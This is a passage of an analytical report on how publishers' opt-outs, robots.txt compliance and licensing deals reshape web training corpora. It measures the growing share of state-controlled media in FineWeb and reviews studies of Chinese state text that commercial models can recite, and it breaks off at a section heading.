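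Publishers have been trying to get the old copies deleted. Skrenta says that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, the foundation leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Common Crawl agreed to remove New York Times articles and confirmed a similar request from Danish publishers, but Reisner found both sets still available. Skrenta denies lying to publishers, but his description of the process implies that the old files still contain the text.

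On April 29, 2026, the News/Media Alliance, which represents American news and magazine publishers, complained that some members had sent removal requests more than two and a half years earlier without result. Its *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026) asked the foundation to delete publishers' work promptly on request and to forbid the use of its archive for AI. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had joined the opt-out.

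In June a second organization, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop copying protected work by the organization's members and remove what it already had. Digital Content Next's lawyers are also examining whether the foundation's assurances to publishers amounted to misrepresentation. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter. Neither organization's letter has the force of a court order.

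Common Crawl keeps a public registry of sites that have opted out, and the Alliance's entry alone lists more than 900 news sites. Common Crawl describes the registry as a way to alert users of the archive to material that owners want excluded. The Alliance replies that the page has no instruction telling those users not to use the material.

The Alliance also questions the foundation's independence. It calculates that more than 60% of 2024 donations came from donors close to leading AI companies or data brokers. Skrenta says that gifts from AI companies cover a small fraction of the foundation's needs and that donors have no say over what it publishes or removes. The two claims aren't directly comparable, since one is about the share of donations and the other is about the share of the foundation's needs. Neither is evidence that a donor influenced how Common Crawl handled a request.

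Deletion would most affect people who start building a corpus afterwards. Developers have already downloaded the archive, and FineWeb holds its own copies of the pages.

Some publishers now also block the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine preserves old versions of web pages. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive*, attributes this to fear that AI companies will collect articles from the archive. More than 340 American local news sites limit the archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab count that Karl Bode cites at Techdirt. Bode objects that the public loses a historical record of local news.

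### Copies on other sites

The Associated Press and Reuters appear in Common Crawl's opt-out registry, but an opt-out covers only the web addresses that a publisher lists. The agencies' customers reprint their articles on other sites, and each customer decides whether to admit crawlers. Readers also paste articles into forums, and aggregators copy them outright.

Copyright protects a reporter's sentences but not the facts in them, so the facts spread further than the wording. Once a newspaper reveals that two council members own shares in the water company, any free site can report it. Skrenta made this argument to Reisner about The Atlantic: "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites."

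That is a fair description of a presidential speech or a football result. It fits an investigation much less well, because the other sites are repeating the outlet that did the reporting, and a local story may have no second source. A short retelling also tends to keep the accusation and drop the documents that support it. Sometimes the only free account comes from a ministry or company that mentions the article to deny it, and a model trained on that account learns the denial in more detail than the evidence.

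Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that even if a site bans GPTBot, its text may also reach OpenAI's training data through users' conversations if the site allows ChatGPT-User. They raise this as a possibility and don't estimate how often it happens.

### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

Two research teams have tested compliance on websites they controlled. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the file on a busy university site every two weeks, making it stricter each time. The last version banned most crawlers from every page. Under a total ban a crawler may fetch only robots.txt itself, so they measured compliance as

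requests for robots.txt / all requests.

A crawler that took no pages scores 100% for compliance. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) built two small sites that banned AI crawlers, linked to them from other pages, and recorded the visits over six months.

| Crawler | Main use | Compliance with a total ban (Kim and colleagues) | Obeyed the ban? (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
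| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training | 100% | Yes |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training | 100% | Yes |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | Public archive | – | Yes |
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | AI search | 100% | Yes |
| Applebot (Apple) | AI search | 4.3% | Yes |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | 20.2% | – |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training | 2.8% | No |
| Headless Chrome (various operators) | Various | 1.1% | – |

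The results for Applebot look contradictory, probably because Applebot was following the rules for Googlebot. According to Apple's documentation, it does this when a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot. Kim and colleagues used such a file, and theirs allowed Googlebot.

Headless Chrome is an ordinary browser run by a program instead of a person. Its low score shows why a scraper's name matters, since a site can't easily write a rule for one that looks like a reader.

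Kim and colleagues found that training crawlers' average compliance was 77% when the whole site was closed to them, but 35% when a single folder was left open. Under this partial ban, ClaudeBot kept to the open folder, but only 30.5% of GPTBot's requests did. Across all kinds of bot, compliance was higher with the partial ban (31%) than with the total one (26%). Some crawlers may have been using an old copy of the rules, since many check robots.txt infrequently. A newspaper that closes only its subscriber pages may therefore get less protection from training crawlers than one that closes its whole site.

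Compliance with robots.txt is much worse among programs that fetch pages to answer questions. Liu and colleagues triggered visits from 23 crawlers that outside companies run for apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never requested the file, and only one read and obeyed it. The built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta obeyed it when the researchers asked them to visit.

Commercial monitoring suggests worse compliance with robots.txt. TollBit, a company that sells AI developers access to publishers' pages, found that 30% of AI bots' scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 bypassed robots.txt, according to Digiday. ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 42%. TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt fails, but it monitors far more sites than the academic teams did. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* describes a later TollBit analysis of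 3,906 publishers, in which bots ignored the rules of European sites more often than those of North American ones. PPC Land reports that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached forbidden addresses.

These percentages include retrieval, so they don't measure how much forbidden text enters training data. When a chatbot fetches a forbidden page to answer a question, it breaks the site's rules but doesn't add the page to a training corpus. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports that visits to collect training data fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits by retrieval bots rose by about 33%.

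Robots.txt, then, seems to stop the main American developers' own crawlers from collecting training data, but it doesn't stop a developer from buying text that someone else has scraped. Digiday's *New data shows publishers face growing AI bot, third-party scraper activity* says AI companies can choose among dozens of scraping tools, many designed to get around bot detection. It is unknown how much the leading developers use these tools to get training data.

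### Licensing deals

Publishers can also license their articles to AI companies whose crawlers they have blocked. Liu and colleagues tracked about 40,000 popular sites and found that 484 removed explicit bans on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies that had announced agreements with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, which owns the New Yorker, and Dotdash Meredith, which owned People and Investopedia. However, a lifted ban does not prove that a publisher has a deal. The British publisher Future removed the ban from more than ten of its sites in May 2024, and its chief executive said three months later that it had no partnership with OpenAI.

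A license may cover training, display or both. A training license lets the developer use articles to adjust a model's weights. A display license lets a chatbot show summaries or quotations, usually with a link, even if the articles never enter the training data.

Axel Springer, the German owner of Bild and Politico, announced an agreement in 2023 that allowed OpenAI to train models on its journalism and to summarize it in ChatGPT's answers. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, licensed its work to Amazon for both purposes in 2025, for a price the Wall Street Journal reported as $20 million to $25 million a year. The Washington Post's 2025 announcement of its agreement with OpenAI mentioned only summaries, quotations and links.

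The largest reported news deal is probably News Corp's with OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, valued the deal in 2024 at more than $250 million over five years. It lets OpenAI display articles and use them to improve its products. Companies seldom publish their contracts, so any total for the industry mixes announced sums with guesses and can't be reliably divided between payments for training and payments for display.

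Licensing prices depend partly on whether developers need permission to train on a text. In June 2025, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had lawfully bought but could not keep a permanent library of pirated ones. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims. The ruling concerned books and doesn't bind other judges. If courts applied the same reasoning to news, publishers' best argument would be more about how a developer obtained an article than about the training itself.

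Some publishers are preparing for that argument. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes a plan to add "search-only" contracts to website terms, bill AI companies that scrape anyway, and sue those that don't pay. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite earlier research in which terms of service restricted 45% of the text in C4, while robots.txt restricted only 5%. But to collect, a publisher would have to persuade a court that a company accepts a contract by crawling its site.

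### Charging by the page

Small publishers can't negotiate with every AI company, so several firms offer to automate the sale of access to their pages. Under pay-per-crawl, which Cloudflare introduced in July 2025, a server responds to an unpaid request with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The crawler can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay, or go without the page. TollBit offers a similar service.

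Other proposals, such as *terms.txt* (2026), would put the terms in a file that crawlers can read. *terms.txt* argues that publishers are using robots.txt as a licensing system, although it can only allow or forbid crawling and cannot state a price or enforce a refusal. Website owners have mostly ignored earlier alternatives. For example, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the "noai" tag, which asks developers not to train on a page, on fewer than 0.2% of the sites they analyzed.

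Charging crawlers also has little effect if they can take pages without paying, as many still do. Websites are especially reluctant to block or charge crawlers that serve several purposes. Liu and colleagues point out that Google uses the same crawler to gather pages for search and for AI training. A newspaper that made Googlebot pay could vanish from search results, so it has to let the crawler in and use a line in robots.txt to ask Google not to train on its pages. According to *terms.txt*, such mixed-use bots make more than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classifies. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 Cloudflare introduced controls that sort AI traffic by what a bot does instead of by its label.

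Thousands of publishers appear in TollBit's data, but that doesn't mean anyone is buying their articles, and there is no evidence yet that pay-per-page systems can replace income from readers. Paying per page also suits retrieval better than training, because a chatbot may fetch a popular article thousands of times to answer questions, while a developer needs to fetch it only once to train on it for years. At a cent per page, a publisher would earn one cent per article from each developer that trained on it.

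### Large developers and open models

Small prices still add up for anyone who wants to copy the whole web. At the same invented price of one cent a page, the pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 archive would cost $21.6 million. A company that can afford the News Corp deal could pay that, but a university group or a nonprofit that publishes open models almost certainly could not, especially every month.

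Blocking already favors the large companies. The Wall Street Journal allows OpenAI's crawlers but blocks Common Crawl's CCBot, so OpenAI can read new articles that are missing from Common Crawl. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, warn that powerful technology firms are "locking up data through exclusive agreements". A non-exclusive contract has the same effect if the publisher blocks everyone who hasn't signed one.

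The Alliance's demands would widen the difference. If Common Crawl banned AI uses of its archive, OpenAI and Anthropic could still use their own crawlers, licenses and stored copies, while makers of open models would lose their main source of text. Limits on crawling can also hurt researchers who have nothing to do with AI. Tori Noble argued in Techdirt in June 2026 that new limits threaten journalists and watchdog groups, who use automated tools to collect public information.

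Publishers can reasonably answer that Common Crawl gives its archive to rich companies on the same terms as to students. Digital Content Next also complains that the foundation promotes the archive to commercial developers. Limiting access to noncommercial users might satisfy both sides, but a company could easily copy a published corpus and train on it without telling anyone.

Open corpora probably lose more journalism than commercial ones do, because a newspaper that contradicts a ministry's free publications may be available only to companies with a contract. Measurements of FineWeb, an open corpus, could therefore exaggerate the shift from journalism toward subsidized text in the data behind ChatGPT or Claude.

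### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI disclosed more in 2020, when it reported that Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's corpus but only 60% of the text used to train the model, because the developers gave other sources extra weight. Without equivalent figures for a current commercial model, outsiders cannot tell whether a licensed newspaper makes up a hundredth of its training text or a millionth. They also cannot tell whether the developer removed old copies of articles after a publisher opted out.

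Testing a model can only partly show whether it was trained on paywalled journalism. If it can reproduce a long passage from a paywalled investigation, the passage was almost certainly in its training data, but it could have come from a license, an old archive, a page whose paywall hid the text only in the browser, or a copy on someone's blog. Failure to reproduce the passage is even less informative, because models mostly memorize text that occurs many times and developers train them not to reproduce articles word for word.

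## Has the share of state-controlled media in training data grown?

In open English-language corpora such as FineWeb, state-controlled media supply a slightly larger share of the pages than in 2013, but less than half their share in early 2017. The larger change is that independent public broadcasters have almost vanished from the newest pages.

Before 2026, researchers had mainly established that state media were present in the web data. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl for 326 sites that follow Chinese censorship rules, including government sites and state media, and found pages from 325. A site with one page in the archive counts the same as a site with a million, so the result doesn't show what share of the archive these sites make up.

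### Counting pages by web address

Li and colleagues measured the amount of state-controlled media in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 by searching for 1,183 web addresses belonging to 640 outlets in State Media Monitor's database. They called the collection of 118 million articles WorldStateMedia. It covers 136 countries and 114 languages, after they dropped countries with few pages and very small languages. About 79 million articles are in English and come from crawls between mid-2013 and mid-2025. The other 39 million come from crawls up to mid-2024.

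The share of pages from controlled outlets does not measure the share of pages that contain propaganda, because matching by address misses state text that other sites reprint and counts everything a state outlet publishes, whatever the subject. The sample articles that Li and colleagues print from controlled outlets include a South African site's story about an album by the Afrobeats singer Davido and a Qatari newspaper's report on an FA Cup draw.

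Reprints may be the more serious problem, at least in Chinese. Matching by web address identifies 0.2% of FineWeb-2's Chinese pages as state media, while *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in another corpus, CulturaX, match state-coordinated text. The gap is wide, but because the corpora differ, it doesn't measure how much Li and colleagues missed.

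Their list also contains only current addresses, so an outlet that moved to a new domain in 2018 will seem to have published less before then.

### From 39% to 93%, but of what?

The headline result is that controlled outlets' part of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The denominator is state media pages alone. Over the same period, state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the two percentages gives each group's share of everything in the crawl:

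- Controlled media, 2013: 0.36% × 38.6% = 0.14%
- Controlled media, 2025: 0.19% × 93.1% = 0.18%
- Independent state media, 2013: 0.36% × 61.2% = 0.22%
- Independent state media, 2025: 0.19% × 5.7% = 0.01%

State-controlled media's share of English pages grew by about a quarter between the first crawl and the last, while independent state media's share fell by 95%. The first crawl has roughly 300,000 pages from state-controlled outlets and 470,000 from independent state outlets, out of 215 million English pages. The last has roughly 350,000 and 20,000, out of 197 million.

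The two endpoints also don't show what happened between them. Li and colleagues publish figures for every crawl but round the state media share to one decimal place, so the middle rows of this table are approximate.

| Crawl | State media, share of all pages | Controlled part of state media | Controlled, share of all pages | Independent, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2013 | 0.36% | 38.6% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
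| August 2016 | 0.5% | 36.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| September 2016 | 0.6% | 59.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Early 2017 | 0.6% | 64.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Early 2020 | 0.2% | 66.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mid-2025 | 0.19% | 93.1% | 0.18% | 0.01% |

Controlled media reached about 0.39% of English pages in early 2017, fell to about a third of that by 2020, and have recovered only a little since. Li and colleagues suggest that the growth of the rest of the web and publishers' bans on crawlers caused the long decline in state media's share. The web's growth must explain most of the decline, because the share had dropped to around 0.2% by 2020, three years before publishers began to ban AI crawlers in large numbers.

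Even a 0.18% share can amount to a lot of text. FineWeb holds more than 15 trillion tokens of English, so if state-controlled outlets supply about 0.2% of them, that is about 30 billion tokens, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Experiments are needed to determine whether so small a share can change a model's answers.

Few developers train only on the newest crawl. Across all of FineWeb's English crawls, about 58% of state media pages come from controlled outlets and 41% from independent ones, based on the sum of the country totals. The 93% share for controlled outlets would apply to a model trained only on the latest pages.

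### The 2016 jump

Between the August and September crawls of 2016, the number of state-controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. Governments can't have doubled their output in a month. Li and colleagues correctly attribute the jump to more controlled content in the crawl, but this doesn't explain why the crawler suddenly found more of it.

The most likely reason is a change in the crawler. That September, Common Crawl began to mine sitemaps, which are lists of pages that websites publish to help search engines find them. Common Crawl's *September 2016 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2016) reports that the foundation added 150,000 sitemaps from high-ranking sites. It accepted up to 5,000 new addresses from most of them and up to 200,000 from each of the top 5,000. This gave it 150 million new addresses, in a crawl of 1.72 billion pages. Common Crawl's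 *October 2016 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2016) reports another 2 billion new addresses the next month.

A news agency with years of dispatches online and a complete sitemap would gain a great deal from this, more than a broadcaster whose pages the crawler had already found through links. The only evidence for this explanation is the close match in timing. The dataset is public, so anyone could count September's new pages by outlet to see whether they came from a few large archives.

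If sitemaps explain the rise from about 40% to 60%, the rise reflects how Common Crawl explored the web and is weak evidence of what governments published. The rise still changed what models trained on, because pages enter the corpus however the crawler finds them.

### The exit of the public broadcasters

The second jump came between the last crawl of 2023 and the first crawl of 2024, when controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 70% to 81%. Li and colleagues date this shift to late 2024 in their text, but their figures for each crawl show it at the start of the year. The share then stayed near 80% for most of 2024, reached 85% in early 2025 and rose to 91% in the March 2025 crawl.

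This time the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from state-controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues conclude from these counts that independent outlets had opted out of crawling. They did not compare the counts with the outlets' robots.txt files, but their conclusion fits what other researchers have found about who bans crawlers. It also fits the best-known case, the BBC, which blocked the crawlers of OpenAI and Common Crawl in 2023, as The Decoder's *The open web hasn't given in to chatbots yet* reported.

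The BBC's ban can't account for the jump alone, because it preceded the last crawl of 2023, in which the mix had hardly changed. But a few more bans could remove most of the independent pages in English. Outlets from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and Ireland supply more than 80% of those pages, and each of these countries has only a few national public broadcasters.

The broadcasters' departure, whatever the reasons for it, leaves FineWeb with plenty of 2025 reporting on Europe and Africa from state-funded outlets under government control, but very little from other state-funded outlets.

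### Voice of America counts as controlled

American outlets supply the most state-controlled pages in English, about 9.2 million across all the crawls, or a fifth of the total. Russian outlets supply 8.3 million. Nearly all of these American pages count as state-controlled because WorldStateMedia applies the 2025 label for Voice of America's parent, the US Agency for Global Media, to every year. With the agency's 2024 label, every American page in the English data would count as independent.

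State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) bases the current label on reported interference in Voice of America's editorial decisions under government-appointed managers. It applies the label only to the federal broadcasters. Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia are separate nonprofits that the agency funds. State Media Monitor now says each needs its own assessment, while Li and colleagues count both as controlled.

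The 93% figure therefore covers outlets such as Qatar's Al Jazeera as well as Russian and Chinese state-controlled media. Outlets from Singapore, South Africa and Qatar each supply more English pages than China's do.

However, the trend holds under different labels. When Li and colleagues applied the 2022 classifications instead, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 33% to 82%. Their share of all English pages rose from about 0.12% to 0.16%, almost the same increase as before but from a lower base. The labels matter more for the pooled data. If the American agency's pages count as independent, controlled outlets account for 46% of all English state media pages rather than 58%.

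An advantage of using one year's labels throughout is that the percentages can change only when page counts change, not when an outlet's label changes. Li and colleagues still plan to obtain State Media Monitor's historical labels and redo the count.

The choice of outlets also affects the independent share. The American public television network PBS dropped out of the database in 2025 and has since returned, according to State Media Monitor's *United States of America (USA)*. If WorldStateMedia followed the 2025 list exactly, it left out PBS's pages, and the independent share was somewhat higher than it appears.

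Voice of America is unlikely to remain a large source of English text. In October 2026 it was broadcasting in eight languages, none of them English, down from 49 before March 2025.

### The missing figure for news

The share of *news* that comes from state-controlled outlets would be more informative than either measure so far. Li and colleagues say so too, but they do not calculate it. Counting only state media pages leaves out the private companies that produce most journalism in English. Counting all English pages brings in recipes, product listings and software manuals, which have little bearing on what a model learns about a war or an election.

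Controlled outlets' share of news pages could have grown a good deal even if their share of all pages had stayed the same. Suppose that 10,000 English pages include 18 from controlled outlets, the 2025 rate, and 500 from other news publishers, a number invented for this example. Controlled outlets then supply 3.5% of the news pages (18 of 518). If the other publishers withdraw 45% of their pages, about the share of their text in the C4 corpus that news sites had restricted by 2024, controlled outlets supply 6.1% (18 of 293) without publishing anything more.

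This calculation shows the direction of the change more reliably than its size. If private newspapers have left the crawl as public broadcasters have, state-controlled media's share of news has risen faster than its share of pages. Measuring how much faster would require classifying all the news in each crawl, which is a large but feasible job.

### Languages with less text

State media make up a far larger part of the web in some smaller languages. They account for 17.8% of FineWeb-2's pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. These totals include controlled, independent and unlabeled outlets, which the table shows separately as percentages of all pages in each language.

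| Language | Pages of all kinds | Controlled | Independent | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 5.2% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 4.7% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 586,000 | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 0.2% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 5.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
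| Arabic | 62 million | 4.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Turkish | 95 million | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Russian | 699 million | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Uyghur total therefore doesn't mean that controlled media wrote 17.8% of the language's web text. The labeled part is 10.4%, and even that may mix opposing sources. The dataset counts Radio Free Asia, which broadcasts in Uyghur for the American government, as controlled media, along with the Chinese outlets it exists to challenge. The published totals don't separate Radio Free Asia from those outlets.

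Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa, is almost the reverse of Uyghur, with independent outlets supplying 97% of its state media pages. These outlets must be foreign, because Nigeria's own state media contribute only 323 pages in all languages other than English. If the foreign broadcasters block Common Crawl, Hausa could lose up to 7% of its new web text at once.

Arabic probably matters most in practice. Its 62 million pages make it a major language for model developers, and state-controlled outlets supply 4.4% of the text, more than twenty times their share in English. State-controlled outlets also publish many pages in Russian, but their share is less than 1% because the rest of the Russian web is so large.

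A high share of state media in a small language may overstate the danger of propaganda, because many of these languages have so little text online that a single broadcaster's weather reports and sports results make up a noticeable part of it. This scarcity also makes state outlets hard to exclude. A developer who removed all of them from the Khmer data would lose 6.8% of the pages, probably including some of the more fluent ones, since Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that web text in low-resource languages is often poor.

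These figures do not show whether the share has grown, because FineWeb-2 groups its pages by language instead of by crawl, and Li and colleagues do not break the languages down by year. It is unknown whether the public broadcasters' exit has shifted the Arabic or Hausa data toward state-controlled media, as it did the English data.

### Russian and Ukrainian accounts of Crimea

Page counts matter more if controlled outlets describe the world differently from everyone else. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues used language models to extract individual factual statements from 269,001 articles by Russian and Ukrainian outlets in the controlled group. They had the models rewrite each statement to make sense on its own, then grouped the statements by topic.

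The English articles include 215,984 from Russian outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. Of the 1,476 topics in English, more than 1,100 contain only Russian statements. These statements cover world affairs broadly, from Edward Snowden's asylum to the civil war in Libya, while the Ukrainian outlets write mostly about Ukraine. The gap is much smaller in the two countries' own languages, where 31,000 Russian articles and 17,951 Ukrainian ones yield almost equal numbers of statements.

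This difference also appears in the statements about Crimea, which Russia seized from Ukraine in 2014. Russian outlets account for 95% to 99% of the English statements on most of the ten Crimea topics. In one Russian statement, the peninsula was "rejoined" to Russia, while in the Ukrainian equivalent Russia "annexed" it. In the native-language articles, Russian outlets account for 64.6% of the statements about the 2014 referendum, and Ukrainian outlets have the larger share on the dispute over the canal that supplied Crimea with water.

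Li and colleagues also tested which features best distinguish the two sides' English articles. A program selected yes-or-no questions one at a time, always the one whose answer would leave the least doubt about which side an article came from. For 93.9% of the articles, the questions included whether the text described Crimea as part of Russia. The two sets of articles evidently differ on the central fact of the dispute, not just in tone.

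A model learning about Crimea in English has many other sources, including encyclopedias, private newspapers and the older pages of public broadcasters. The comparison also leaves out Ukraine's independent state media, which supply three-quarters of the country's state media pages in languages other than English. So the Russian share of these statements is not the Russian share of what a model reads about Crimea. It does show how far a government can outpublish its opponent in a foreign language when it pays for the text. (The same paper includes an experiment with retrieval, in which state media shifted models' answers about disputed territories.)

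### Accurate and partisan sources

State control of an outlet is not a direct measure of its accuracy. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings to compare the factual reporting of outlets in FineWeb's first release of 2020 and in one from 2025. Outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46% of the tokens in the 2020 release and 0.26% in the 2025 release.

They describe this as a relative fall of 41.3%, although the published percentages give 43.5%, a trivial difference. A more serious weakness is that the comparison uses only two releases, and neighboring crawls can differ a lot. In Li and colleagues' data, state media's share of English pages doubled from 0.2% to 0.4% between two consecutive crawls in 2018, and controlled outlets' share of that state media dropped ten percentage points in the next crawl before recovering. Much of the fall from 0.46% to 0.26%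 could therefore be noise. The fall is still credible because it is consistent with the blocking rates and the disappearance of public broadcasters.

In a rough comparison of the two studies, highly factual outlets supplied about 3.5 times as much of FineWeb as controlled state media did in early 2020, and about 1.5 times as much by 2025. Most of that change comes from the loss of highly factual outlets, and comparatively little from growth in controlled ones. The comparison mixes tokens with pages and leaves out the many outlets on neither list. It also assumes that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured their percentages against all the text in each release, which they do not state.

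Their figures for partisan sources are harder to use, because they give three sets that don't agree.

| Sources | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing "hyperpartisan" content | 2020 to 2025 | 19.3% to 24.8% of tokens |
| Left-wing "hyperpartisan" content | 2020 to 2025 | 18.9% to 22.4% of tokens |
| All "hyperpartisan" domains, by audience | 2020 to 2025 | 27.7% to 31.0% of tokens |
| Left-wing and right-wing domains | Before and after 2023 | up 54.6% and 43.5% |

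The sum of the first two rows rises from 38.2% to 47.2%, well above the third row. They probably differ because the first two rows use Media Bias/Fact Check's political ratings, while the third uses the data on Twitter audiences.

The last row is more puzzling. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti add that balanced domains' share fell by 11.3% over the same period. If the three groups make up all of the text, those changes imply that partisan domains' share rose from roughly 19% to 28%, a much steeper increase than from 27.7% to 31.0%. The different periods may explain part of the gap. Partisan sites' share grew in every version, but the relative increase could be anywhere from 12% to about 50%.

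These percentages are presumably shares of the text from sites that have a rating. They can't be shares of all of FineWeb, because political sites do not make up a third of the English web. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) had language models judge the political leaning of documents sampled from four pretraining corpora, based on each document's text. On average, only about 5.4% of the documents leaned left or right. Depending on the corpus, there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

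The label "hyperpartisan" is also broader than it sounds, because it covers any site that one party's voters shared much more than the other's. The word pairs that distinguish the left-wing group include "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH" (the National Institutes of Health, which funds American medical research), and the right-wing group's pairs include "Jesus" with "God". A university newspaper or a church can evidently qualify, so some of the growth from 27.7% to 31.0% may have come from academic or religious content.

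## Does state media in the training data change what models say?

State media in the training data probably does change what models say, most clearly when they are asked about the government behind it in that government's language. State-controlled outlets supply only about 0.18% of the newest English pages in FineWeb. But a model that answers a question about Chinese politics in Chinese draws on a narrower body of text, in which official wording is far more common.

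Waight and colleagues ran six studies to test whether state media in training data changes models' answers. They looked for Chinese state text in an open corpus, checked whether commercial models could reproduce it, and added it to the training data of a small model. They then compared commercial models' answers in different languages, first about China and finally about 37 other countries. They accept that none of these studies is decisive alone. Only the small-model experiment changed the training data and measured the effect.

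### Official wording on ordinary websites

China's Publicity Department, which directs the Communist Party's propaganda, gives newspapers scripts to print. Some of the first study's team had already traced 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 to government scripts. For the study, the team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They compared both sets with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl.

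They cut each document into overlapping sequences of five words. If two documents contain *n* and *m* sequences, with no repeats, and share *k* of them, their similarity is

*k* / √(*n* × *m*).

If a web page has 400 sequences, a script has 100, and they share 40, their score is 40 / √(400 × 100) = 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. Two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

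About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, and was highest for plenums of the party's Central Committee. Pages about soccer and the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia. However, that share counts only pages at Wikipedia's own address, while the 1.64% includes copies of state-coordinated text on any website. When they searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the scripts, 0.13% of documents matched. By this fairer comparison, state-coordinated text is about 12 times as common as Wikipedia's.

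Only 12% of the matching documents are on known Chinese government or news sites, so a domain blocklist would miss most of them. The ten domains with the most matches include Xinhua and the central government's website, but also a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Most of these pages share only passages with a script. The researchers think more of the matches come from stock official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet than from newspapers that carry the scripts.

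A match shows that a page contains official language, but not who wrote the page or whether its author agrees with the government. A foreign newspaper that quotes a party communiqué at length to criticize it could also match. The count also leaves out most of what state outlets publish. When the team compared a sample of CulturaX with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and transcripts of state television's evening news, the match rates were higher.

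### Phrases that models can finish

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models could recite state text. The team selected the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were most distinctive of state-coordinated text in CulturaX, and the 1,000 most distinctive of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending.

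They measured the difference by *edit distance*, the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. They counted a phrase as memorized if the distance was below 0.4. The five models they tested (GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus) completed 3% to almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for the ordinary phrases.

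Political slogans are formulaic, so a model might guess the ending without having seen the particular text. To check, the researchers measured how predictable each phrase was in a sample of about 9.5 million CulturaX documents. If an opening has several endings that occur with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

which is zero when there is only one ending and grows as the endings become more varied. The median was 0.836 for state phrases and 0.002 for ordinary ones. Many of the ordinary phrases that the paper gives as examples are website boilerplate, such as a notice that an article represents only its author's views, which hardly ever varies. The state phrases were harder to guess, yet the models finished them at least as often.

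A model could still have learned a slogan from any page that quoted it. The team therefore looked for longer passages, choosing three sentences at random from each of 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models reproduced 37 different passages between them. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 26, including a word-for-word passage about training legal officials to be loyal to the party. These are a tiny proportion of the total, but a few long passages are enough to show that such articles were in the training data. Recitation can't show how much state text the data contained or whether it affected the models' opinions.

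### Adding state news to a small model

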